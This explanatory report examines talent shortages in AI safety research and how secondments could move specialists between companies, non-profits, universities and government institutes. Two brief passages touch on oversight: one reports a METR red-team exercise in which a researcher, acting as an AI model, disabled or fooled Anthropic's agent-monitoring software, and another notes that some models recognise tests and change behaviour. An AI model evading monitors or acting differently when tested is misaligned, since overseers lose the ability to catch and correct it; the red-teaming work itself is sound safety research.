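# Talent shortages in AI safety research and secondment schemes for moving specialists between organisations

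## Who does AI safety research, and what a secondment is

AI safety research is technical and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People in the field test what models can do, for instance whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network. They also look for ways to make models behave as intended (alignment), study how models work internally (interpretability), and draft rules and standards for releasing them (governance). Employers report that they cannot find enough experienced people for this work, although thousands of newcomers apply every year. One response is a secondment, in which a specialist from one organisation works at another for a year or two and then returns.

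The technical half of the field has fairly settled divisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists four areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is, and companies base release decisions on it. Development covers the methods engineers use before release, from specifying the behaviour they want to verifying that the finished system shows it. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for the failures and misuse that happen anyway, and it became a separate heading in 2026 after a year of growing incidents. The document covers only technical work, though many of the organisations on its list of contributors also do policy research.

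### Four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable models. They have access to those models before anyone else, and they know how the models were trained and how their own staff use them. Outsiders learn these things only with a company's consent. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, obtained access in early 2026 to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes that access as unprecedented.

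Universities train the researchers whom other organisations hire. METR's new staff in the spring of 2026, for example, included people straight out of leading PhD programmes. University groups working on AI safety include Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. University researchers also have economists, lawyers and statisticians nearby, and tenure lets professors spend years on questions that companies have no immediate need to answer.

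Non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI can offer an outside judgement. METR relies mainly on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. But it is not completely independent, because it uses a good deal of free credit for running the companies' models, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

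Government institutes have public authority and funding. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the AI safety institutes of Japan and Korea. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. AI companies let it test leading models before release. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so it can get test results to ministers more directly than any university department can.

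The four kinds of employer contribute to one literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) draws its collection of AI safety papers partly from a list that includes Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley's center, METR and UK AISI. People also move between these employers. Leung, for example, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. That move was a change of job rather than a secondment, so OpenAI had no claim to get Leung back.

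### The forms a temporary move can take

In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed term and keeps the original job open. The lender is the home organisation and the borrower is the host organisation. The University of Exeter distinguishes an external secondment from a business trip because the employee, though still under contract to the university, works on the host's instructions and for the host's purposes. Keele University's *Secondment Guidance 2026* does not allow managers to authorise a secondment if they cannot hold the person's post open. The Local Government Association's *A guide to the law on secondments* (2020) describes the usual payment arrangement, in which the home organisation keeps paying the salary and invoices the host for it, plus on-costs. UK Civil Service guidance distinguishes outward secondments, from a department to an outside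 body, from inward ones, but the original employer remains the employer in both.

Other arrangements differ from this pattern. A rotation is a standing arrangement in which people fill a post one after another for fixed terms, and most return to their home organisations afterwards. A leave of absence is a break from one job, usually unpaid, during which the person may work for someone else. A joint appointment gives one person part-time posts at two organisations. (The Singapore document lists one contributor, James Petrie, under both the Future of Life Institute and the University of Oxford, which could reflect a joint appointment or an honorary title.) A co-funded post is a single post whose cost two or more organisations share. A fellowship is a fixed-term placement, usually with a mentor, for someone with no home organisation to return to. In an embedded placement, someone spends time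 inside another organisation, with access to its staff and systems, while still working for their own employer.

| Form | Who employs the person | Who pays | Who directs the work | Job to return to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Home organisation | Home organisation, which usually bills the host | Host organisation | Yes |
| Rotation | Home or host, depending on the scheme | Usually the host, directly or by reimbursement | Host organisation | Usually |
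| Leave of absence | Host organisation, during the leave | Host organisation | Host organisation | Yes, up to a limit that the home organisation sets |
| Joint appointment | Both, part-time | Each pays its own share | Each directs its own share | Neither job stops |
| Co-funded post | Usually one of the funders | Two or more organisations | Usually the employing organisation | Not as a rule |
| Fellowship | Often nobody: the fellow receives a stipend | Host organisation or an outside funder | The fellow, with a mentor | No |
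| Embedded placement | The person's own employer | The person's own employer | The person's own employer, within limits that the host sets | The person never leaves it |

A specialist on secondment works on the host organisation's questions, whereas one on an embedded placement works on their own organisation's. In work that METR published in March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although METR adds that monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Someone on secondment to Anthropic might have run the same attack, but they would have reported to an Anthropic manager, and the company would presumably have decided what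 to make public.

Fellowships bring new people into the field, while a secondment moves someone who already works in it and leaves a gap at their own organisation. Anthropic's 2026 fellowship programme offered four months with a company mentor, a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows were to work mostly with open-source models and public tools, so they saw less of the company's systems than METR's visitor did in three weeks. Anthropic did not guarantee jobs, but more than 40 per cent of earlier fellows received a full-time offer.

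### Why organisations lend people

One organisation can get codified knowledge from another by asking for documents, because people can put this knowledge into manuals, code and blueprints. Tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and cannot easily write down, is much harder to move. For example, a tester's report on an AI model can state the model's version, the task and the criteria for success, as Casper and colleagues ask. But some frontier models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour in response, and a tester who has watched this happen many times probably spots it sooner than one who has only read about it.

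In *Learning by Seconding*, Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein compare three ways an organisation can acquire knowledge. One is learning by doing, in which staff improve with experience and teach one another. Colleagues who trust each other and talk every day pass on tacit knowledge easily, but people who have all learned in the same place have little new to tell each other.

Learning by hiring solves that problem, because a recruit brings knowledge from outside. UK AISI has recruited technical staff this way from companies, universities and non-profits. But a recruit arrives without ties to the existing staff, who may go on treating the newcomer as an outsider. Kolympiris and colleagues cite research by Agrawal and others in which hiring a star brought the existing staff no noticeable benefit.

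An organisation that learns by seconding sends one of its own people to work at another organisation and later takes them back. At the host, the person sees how people make decisions and which routines they really follow. On returning, they explain this to colleagues they already know. *Learning by Seconding* calls someone with ties to both places "double embedded". Its evidence comes from academics seconded to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research in every non-medical science. Their colleagues at home went on to raise considerably more NSF money than comparable academics elsewhere. "I came back knowing how funding decisions were made," one of the secondees told the researchers. This setting is very different from AI safety, and knowledge of how a funder makes decisions may be easier to pass on than knowledge of how to test a model.

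The theory explains what the home organisation gains only if the secondee returns. If the secondee takes a job at the host, the home organisation has lost an employee, as in any resignation, and the host has learned by hiring. Hosts borrow people because they get someone experienced now, with an outside view. The NSF relies heavily on such loans. In 2016, academics on loan made up 28 per cent of its scientific workforce.

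### Chip makers and economists

In the late 1980s, American chip makers lent staff on a large scale to SEMATECH, a research consortium that set out in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The US Department of Defense paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Its fourteen member companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, supplied much of the staff, typically for two years at a time. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected these "assignees" to bring technical and practical knowledge back to their firms.

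The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set out the terms in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). The member company paid the assignee's salary and SEMATECH reimbursed it. SEMATECH would not hire an assignee permanently without the company's consent, because companies would otherwise have been reluctant to send their best people. One company screened seven applicants for each one it put forward. It wanted people with about five years' service, long enough to have built contacts inside the firm. The theory of double embedding would recommend the same, because returning engineers need those contacts to pass on what they have learned.

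SEMATECH also shared knowledge on paper. In November 1988 it gave each member the full plans and specifications of its new chip factory and held a three-day workshop about them. It then sent out an 11-hour videotape and written answers to 194 questions from participants. Six members planned to use the technology in their own factories, so documents and a workshop were an effective way to share knowledge about a building.

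Five of the seven executives whom GAO interviewed for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) nevertheless thought assignees were the most effective means of transfer. One preferred workshops and seminars, and one preferred written reports. By then assignees held 212 of the 336 management and technical posts in SEMATECH's operating divisions. These are only seven opinions, from companies that had helped to pay for the scheme, and they don't measure what the assignees passed on, but the executives were able to compare assignees with written reports.

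The US Council of Economic Advisers, which supplies the president with economic analysis, borrows staff on different terms. Its senior economists are typically on leave from universities, government agencies or research organisations, and most arrive in the summer and stay for an academic year. In 2026 its vice chairman, Christopher Phelan, was on leave from the University of Minnesota, and one of its chief economists, Brian Wheaton, was on leave from UCLA. The NBER, a research organisation to which many American economists belong, has announced similar moves by professors from Harvard, Wisconsin and Columbia. The practice dates back at least to the Obama years, when the council issued a recruiting notice, *CEA Senior Economist Opportunities*, that is nearly word for word the same as the current one. Kolympiris and colleagues count the council among their examples of secondment, although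 the council itself describes most of these people as "on leave".

Borrowing staff lets a small office cover nearly every field of economics with people who are up to date in their subjects. Most of them soon leave, though, and some posts need people who stay longer. Steven Braun, for example, has directed the council's macroeconomic forecasting since 1996.

Home organisations can also limit how long their staff stay away. The University of Chicago allowed tenured professors one year of leave and required them to petition for more. Austan Goolsbee left Chicago to join President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later became its chairman. He had the university's permission to extend his leave and was in his third year away, according to Financial Advisor's *Obama Advisor Goolsbee Is Returning to the University of Chicago*.

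## Finding out which people are in short supply

An organisation that lends a specialist loses someone useful for a year or two. Before asking for such a loan, anyone setting up a scheme needs to know which people the field lacks and why. The general claim that AI safety is short of talent is not specific enough. If the field had plenty of people who can run experiments but very few who can judge which experiments are worth running, a scheme that moved experimenters around would achieve little.

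### How many people there are

The best available count, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the field. A researcher looked for AI safety organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The count included 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher had estimated the whole field at about 400 people in 2022.

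The list covers people at organisations known for AI safety, a slightly different group from the people who do AI safety research. A university researcher who spends half the week on safety and half on ordinary machine learning may not appear on it. After publication, a member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the centre had about 18 technical staff, compared with 10 on the list, and that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged on the list. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An unknown number of these errors cancel out.

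The largest uncertainty is how many safety staff the frontier AI companies have. Olson (2026) made a rough count in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of that column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 list has only 105 people across the first three companies. For OpenAI alone, the two figures are about 200 and 25. Six months of hiring can hardly explain that gap, so the two counts must have used different definitions of safety work. Using Olson's number in the list would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400.

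Counts of vacancies have the same problem. LinkedIn's chief executive said in the autumn of 2026 that vacancies in AI safety had risen by 91 per cent in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). But "AI safety" there covers jobs ranging from technical research to policy analysis, and one of the article's examples is a Google job in child and family safety. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, handled a similar problem more strictly by first defining an AI development job, then building a classifier to find such jobs in US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. A funder could commission the same exercise for AI safety, although postings would miss jobs that employers fill through acquaintances, and there are probably many of these in this field.

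### What employers said in 2024 and in 2025

Most of the evidence on which kinds of people are in demand comes from two sets of interviews by MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) reports the first set, held in the winter and spring of 2024 with 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Each spoke for between half an hour and two hours on condition of anonymity.

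The interviewers sorted researchers into three types. Connectors think up new lines of research by relating theory to experimental results. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but are most useful as managers and communicators, because they make other people more productive.

Safety teams at frontier AI companies mainly wanted experienced iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators too. Most had grown up around one founder's idea and did not need a second person with a different one. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, and began to need them badly as they approached 20 staff. Almost no organisations were looking for connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one.

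Commenters raised two objections to the study. One was that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. That seems right, and the study was deliberately brief about the people needed to found new organisations. The other objection came from someone familiar with Anthropic's interpretability team, which in April 2024 had called managers its most important hire. A co-author replied that the two findings were compatible, because each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. An employer can therefore ask for far more iterators than managers but be unable to hire the iterators until it has found the managers.

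For the second study, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up his impressions. His write-up does not give the number of people who made each point, and the governance findings rest on fewer conversations than the technical ones. The main finding was that organisations have too few senior people who can supervise juniors. Even organisations with money to hire could grow only as fast as their supervisors could take on new staff, though some of the larger ones had spare supervisors and were waiting for new posts to get through their own bureaucracy.

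The supervision problem had got worse, or at least more prominent, since 2024. Yams and colleagues had set out to test the common claim that research leadership was the field's main constraint, and had found it only partly true, chiefly at mid-sized organisations. By late 2025 the supervision problem was the main explanation for how technical organisations hired. Employers still wanted iterators but expected AI to take over much of the iterators' work, and most of the technical organisations thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. MATS did not formally check how the 2024 answers had held up, and it asked about a wider range of jobs the second time, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

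Two of the gaps that interviewees described in 2025 are hard to close with training courses. Candidates for governance jobs often did not know how government works, such as which agencies exist, how a regulator gets its powers, and when a proposal has a chance. Interviewees thought people could learn this only by working in government. Frontier AI companies need engineers who can build a safety measure into a product without making the model worse at everything else. Nobody can practise that outside such a company, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Both gaps are in tacit knowledge of a particular kind of workplace, which a secondment there could plausibly supply.

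### Many newcomers and few supervisors

Meanwhile, the supply of beginners has grown greatly. In spring 2026, a field-builder (someone who works on recruiting and training people for the field) gathered the published evidence and expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships that year, about twice as many people as the September 2025 count found in the entire field. These fellows are also a selected group. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications for each intake.

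The number of jobs has not kept up. Between 2022 and 2025 the field grew by about 700 people, or about 230 a year, which is roughly one additional job for every ten fellows now finishing. This comparison exaggerates the problem because hiring may well have sped up in 2026, people who leave jobs create vacancies, and the same person often goes through two or three programmes before getting a job and so is counted more than once. Still, these effects would have to be large to close the gap.

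According to the MATS interviewees, organisations do not hire more of these people because somebody would have to supervise them. A junior researcher needs an experienced one to say which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations whose senior researchers are already busy look for recruits who can manage on their own, mostly people who have done the job before. The juniors they turn away miss the years of supervised work that would have developed that judgement. A few years later, the field has fewer supervisors than it might have had, and organisations are still as cautious about hiring juniors.

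To illustrate how large the gap could be, suppose that a supervisor with time to spare can take on three newcomers, and that 2,250 fellows, the middle of the forecast range, all want supervised jobs. They would need 750 such supervisors, but the September 2025 count found only 620 people of any rank in technical organisations. If half the fellows went elsewhere or had been counted twice, the field would still need 375. At the MATS author's more generous ratio of five to ten recruits per manager, 2,250 fellows would need between 225 and 450 supervisors.

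The same invented figures show why the field's growth is slow to solve the problem. If 150 supervisors had room for three newcomers each, they could take 450. If one in ten of those newcomers were ready to supervise after three years, the field would gain 45 supervisors and 135 places, but several thousand more fellows would have finished by then.

None of these sources includes the number of supervisors who actually have time to spare, which is the number anyone planning a secondment scheme needs most. A funder could easily collect it by asking each organisation how many people each senior researcher supervises, how many more they could take, and what else fills their week. If the rest of their week is largely administration, hiring an administrator would free up more time for supervision than borrowing a scientist would.

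It would also help to know what the fellows are learning. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg labelled the projects on offer at four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) by research theme. These themes indicate which subjects will have more researchers in a few years, but not whether anybody is learning to run a team.

### Managers, operators and grantmakers

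The AI safety field mainly trains researchers. In the spring of 2026, there were more than 20 research fellowships and about seven for other kinds of work. The non-research fellowships together took roughly 300 fellows a year.

A research manager supports and supervises researchers but need not lead the research. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours called research management a substantial bottleneck. Most people who care about AI safety want to do research rather than manage it, and the job calls for some familiarity with the research as well as experience of managing people. 80,000 Hours also saw a lack of founders, communicators and executives, and thought that someone who had managed a team of 30 or more could be very useful even without much direct experience of AI.

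Senior operations staff seem nearly as hard to find. Organisations can usually recruit an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but running a fellowship programme or serving as chief of staff takes more knowledge of who is doing what and why. People who run training programmes reported in 2026 that a research job typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five meet the basic requirements. Those requirements included "strong mission alignment", and the people reporting the gap had a reason to stress it because they were about to open a training programme for generalists, the Generator Residency.

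A former grantmaker recently estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and good projects go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Foundations have been hiring. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving, probably the field's largest funder, tripled its technical AI safety team. But when an experienced researcher becomes a grantmaker, the field loses a supervisor, which is partly why foundations often appoint young people and let them learn on the job.

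Legislation could soon create a shortage of AI auditors as well. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a bill before the Massachusetts legislature would make AI companies undergo a yearly audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Auditors would need to understand both the models and how companies govern themselves. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the necessary skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for such audits, thought the problem was serious but not insurmountable. Two members of Congress are working on a federal bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors. Planners can prepare for this kind of shortage by working out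 from the text of a law how many audits it will require and when.

These accounts agree partly because they share a source. The 80,000 Hours article grew out of a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. Kidd also guided both MATS interview studies, and the field-builder who reviewed the evidence in 2026 drew heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking. MATS knows the employers well, but it also trains people for them and raises money for that training, so another organisation with no training programme should repeat the interviews.

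### Is the shortage real?

Economists usually speak of a shortage when employers offer at least the going rate and still cannot fill their posts. Neither MATS study measured that. Many of the 2024 interviewees said they would like about 50 more iterators, with ten amplifiers to manage them, but this doesn't show that they had funded, advertised posts for them.

METR comes closest to showing a shortage in the economist's sense. METR (2026) advertised a research post in March at between $285,548 and $503,116 a year, and the advertisement was still up on 12 June. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so lack of money was not the reason. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR, then 35 people, would ideally be many times larger, and that it could raise the funds but could not find enough suitable people. The Chinese financial news site 金融界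 carried the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The advertisement is weaker evidence than it looks, since an organisation that wants to grow may leave one up permanently and hire several people through it. It also does not show how many applicants METR rejected, or how good they were.

Job applicants give a different account. In 2026 two researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety or had recently done so, and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience, and most came from technology, policy, law, government and similar fields. One had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Commenting on the findings, a public-health specialist with more than 20 years' experience reported hearing from several people that former government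 employees were too rigid for AI safety.

Employers confirmed part of this. One had received 670 applications for a single post, and another could routinely pick out at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified to go forward. An organisation that hires one of 20 plausible applicants and still reports a shortage should be able to say what the other 19 lacked.

Personal connections seem to decide many of these cases. The same two researchers had earlier heard from seven people who run or staff AI safety organisations. Four said they usually filled operations and management jobs through someone they knew, and two more implied it. One leader no longer considered hiring a serious problem, having just found the right person through a referral. MATS Research found much the same among technical employers, who trust a recommendation from a respected colleague more than interviews, credentials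 or publications.

A supervisor can lose months to a bad recruit, so when supervisors are scarce it makes sense for employers to hire people whom somebody can vouch for. Applications have also become less informative, because candidates use AI to write CVs that match the advertisement. One recruiter had met people who could not talk about the experience on their own CV. Some candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while one person with a less obvious background did very well. This suggests that employers can both overrate and underrate outsiders when judging them on paper.

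Most of the professionals interviewed came forward after reading an article about how badly the field recruits, so they are unlikely to be typical. Nobody checked whether they would have been good at the jobs they failed to get.

Much of the disagreement is about how well a manager must understand the research. 80,000 Hours believes that project managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers. Several employers the two researchers interviewed thought a senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this was possible without a great deal of individual help. Another, who had hired many people for technical work, would choose a researcher with some management experience over a business-school graduate who had managed people at a technology company. This commenter thought the researcher could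 learn to manage adequately, but the manager could not learn enough of the science to set priorities. If this is right, good managers from other industries will not relieve the shortage of supervisors, though they could take over the parts of the job that do not require scientific judgement.

An organisation can find out which explanation fits its own case from records that it mostly has already.

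| What to record | If suitable people are scarce | If selection is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill a post | Long, even when the search is wide and decisions are quick | Long because of many stages, slow decisions or an unclear job description |
| Pay offered | Rising, and good candidates still decline | Flat, or attractive to many people whom the employer rejects |
| Qualified applicants per post | Few, when an outside assessor applies fixed criteria | Many, with one hired and no clear reason for refusing the rest |
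| Later performance of near-miss candidates | Clearly worse than that of the people hired | About as good, at other employers or in trials |
| Performance of recruits without connections | Worse than that of people who came through a referral | About the same |

The performance of candidates who only just failed to get a job is the most informative item and the one employers are least likely to have on file. An employer could collect it by offering short paid trials to a few people it would otherwise have rejected, and having the work marked by an assessor who does not know which candidates they are. Some of the MATS interviewees wanted four-week trials because an organisation could then look at four or five times as many people. Others complained that even a three-month fellowship is too short to tell whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. A four-week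 trial is therefore a doubtful test for a future research lead, though a reasonable one for an operations manager.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If poor selection is to blame, borrowing specialists from another organisation won't fix it, and common assessment standards would help more. One of the professionals recommended the former US Presidential Management Fellows programme, in which every federal agency accepted a single national assessment and those who passed had two paid years to prove themselves. A similar programme for AI safety would need dozens of independent employers to trust the same test.

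Both explanations are probably true, but of different jobs. The case for a real shortage is strongest for people who can set a research direction and supervise others, because employers of every kind report this shortage and such people take years to develop. The case is much weaker for operations and general management, where there is the most evidence of employers rejecting plausible candidates, and junior researchers are not scarce.

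### What automation changes

AI systems now do much of the work that junior researchers used to be hired for, and this is changing which people are scarce. In late 2025, interviewees told MATS Research that some teams at frontier AI companies had completely changed how they worked within three years, and now had AI agents writing whole software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than junior ones, because they noticed when code was badly designed and sent it back. Juniors often accepted what the agent produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

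It may fall sooner. METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon has grown roughly eightfold since MATS finished its interviews. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks.

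The work in those tests looks a lot like the iterator's speciality, running experiments to somebody else's plan, but not like choosing the plan. The results of choosing a plan are harder to score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks as well, but an organisation still needs someone who can tell a good result from one that only looks good. 80,000 Hours expects the field to rely increasingly on mid-career managers who can check what AI systems produce and coordinate teams of people and agents.

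AI agents could ease or worsen the shortage of supervisors. They might take over enough routine work to give senior researchers more time for juniors. Or senior researchers might spend that time supervising agents, which need no salary or career advice, and take on fewer people. The field would then lose the junior jobs in which its present supervisors trained, and the shortage of supervisors would worsen some years later, unless AI systems could do the supervising too by then.

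Better models also make more work for the people who test them. Kinniment and colleagues had to use harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. Somebody has to invent each new set and find skilled people to attempt it for comparison. Barnes told Business Insider that METR ought to be doing far more work than its staff can cover.

Some recruiters have already turned to more experienced candidates. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, added three programmes for them in early November. The Anthropic Residency pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive prepares technical people for policy work. Both M3 and the Longitude course came out of the Generator Residency. Established people often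 already have good jobs, and their absence would affect their employers.

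## Why specialists gather in AI companies

If Olson's rough headcount is right, four frontier AI companies employ more than a quarter of the people working on AI safety. They probably employ a larger share of the experienced people, although published counts do not break staff down by seniority. A secondment can move some of that experience elsewhere without anyone resigning, but whether a particular person will go depends on what keeps them at their company.

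### Salaries and shares

Salary alone cannot explain why specialists around San Francisco gather in AI companies. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's advertisement for safety researchers there, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, had a fairly narrow pay range. By March Anthropic had raised and widened the range, and its top was almost exactly the same as in *Member of Technical Staff*, METR's advertisement for researchers across the bay in Berkeley. METR appears to have been offering less in April 2025, judging by its *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement, although that was a different job. METR is also unusually well funded, and smaller non-profits probably cannot match these salaries.

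The gap in London is much wider. The lowest salary in Anthropic's spring 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist*, was 1.8 times the highest in UK AISI's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. UK AISI reaches even that level only by adding a large allowance to civil service pay. The top package in its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* (2025) was £145,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". UK AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, which would add about £20,000 a year on that salary.

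Academic pay is lower still. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), which was founded by universities and uses their job titles, was offering research associates about a third of UK AISI's top figure. These were general research posts rather than safety posts, and a professor would earn more.

| Employer | Job | Advertised yearly pay | Shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Alignment researcher or engineer | $315,000–$340,000 (January 2026); $350,000–$500,000 (March 2026) | Yes |
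| METR, Berkeley | Senior software engineer (2025); researcher (2026) | $240,558–$318,138 (April 2025); $285,548–$503,116 (March 2026) | No |
| Anthropic, London | Alignment researcher or engineer | £250,000–£270,000 (January 2026); £260,000–£370,000 (May 2026) | Yes |
| UK AISI, London | Research scientist (2025); red team (2026) | Up to £145,000 (October 2025); £65,000–£145,000 (July 2026) | No |
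| The Alan Turing Institute, London | Research associate; senior research associate | £45,505–£51,465; £57,000–£58,482 (August 2026) | No |

The gap in pay is wider than salaries suggest, because AI companies also give employees shares, and non-profits and governments have none to give. Employees of technology companies normally come to own, or "vest", their shares in stages, often over four years. Anyone who resigns loses the shares that have not vested.

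Suppose a researcher joins with a share grant worth $800,000, a quarter of which vests each year, and the company triples in value over the first two years. If they resign then, they keep shares worth $1.2 million and give up another $1.2 million. Spending the next two years at a non-profit on the same salary would cost them $600,000 a year. Many companies also make new grants to existing staff, so a researcher may always have unvested shares to lose by leaving.

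A secondment can get round this problem. The person is still employed by the company, so their shares can keep vesting, whereas unpaid leave may pause vesting. But someone who tests AI models for a government while owning shares in the company that made them has an obvious conflict of interest.

### Computing power, unreleased models and live products

Companies can also offer better conditions for research. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, argue that AI research now needs datasets, specialised chips and cloud computing that few universities can afford. This part of their argument is plausible but unproven, because they measured pay and job moves, not how strongly access to computing power attracts researchers to companies.

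UK AISI provides some indirect evidence. It advertises access to unreleased models and "ample compute", and it has recruited its technical staff for much less than companies pay. Access probably helped, although some recruits may have come mainly because they wanted to work in public service. A government can offer two of the companies' main attractions if it has the money and the companies cooperate.

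People can learn to build safety measures into a live product only inside a company. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed suggested giving trainees a shared computing cluster and a large codebase to practise on. That would teach them to find their way around a big system, but not how a safety measure performs with millions of real users.

AI companies also attract specialists from outside computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* (2026) reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek had joined Anthropic and that Alexander Imas had joined Google, all three on leave from their universities. The companies offered data, computing power and better pay, and taking leave let the economists keep their university posts. Temporary moves already happen, but many take people into the companies.

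### Academics who left for industry

The best evidence on departures covers AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. Akcigit and colleagues linked academic papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. In 2021 the top 1 per cent of earners in industry made $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in universities. The gap was far smaller for most researchers, with men averaging about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities between 2011 and 2021.

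Companies tend to recruit people early in their careers. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were more likely to move to industry if they worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, or if they were often cited. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* highlights an estimate from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and co-authors, 2025) that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This estimate comes from a statistical model and compares two extremes, so it is a poor guide to ordinary researchers.

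Having one paper accepted at a leading AI conference can make a researcher more likely to move to a big technology firm. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted work to one such conference between 2017 and 2020. The conference publishes its referees' scores and the papers it rejects. Luck plays a part in which borderline papers get in, so the economists could compare accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who might otherwise have become supervisors themselves. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the big firms and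 women more likely to get a tenure-track job.

Researchers publish less after they move to companies. In Akcigit and colleagues' data, those who left universities permanently wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, although the chance that a given person would patent anything rose by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, five years on, people who had joined big firms were publishing 46 per cent fewer AI papers than people who had taken tenure-track posts. They estimate that about 1,000 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result, but they are cautious about that total because some researchers may try to attract an offer by publishing unusually fast just before they move.

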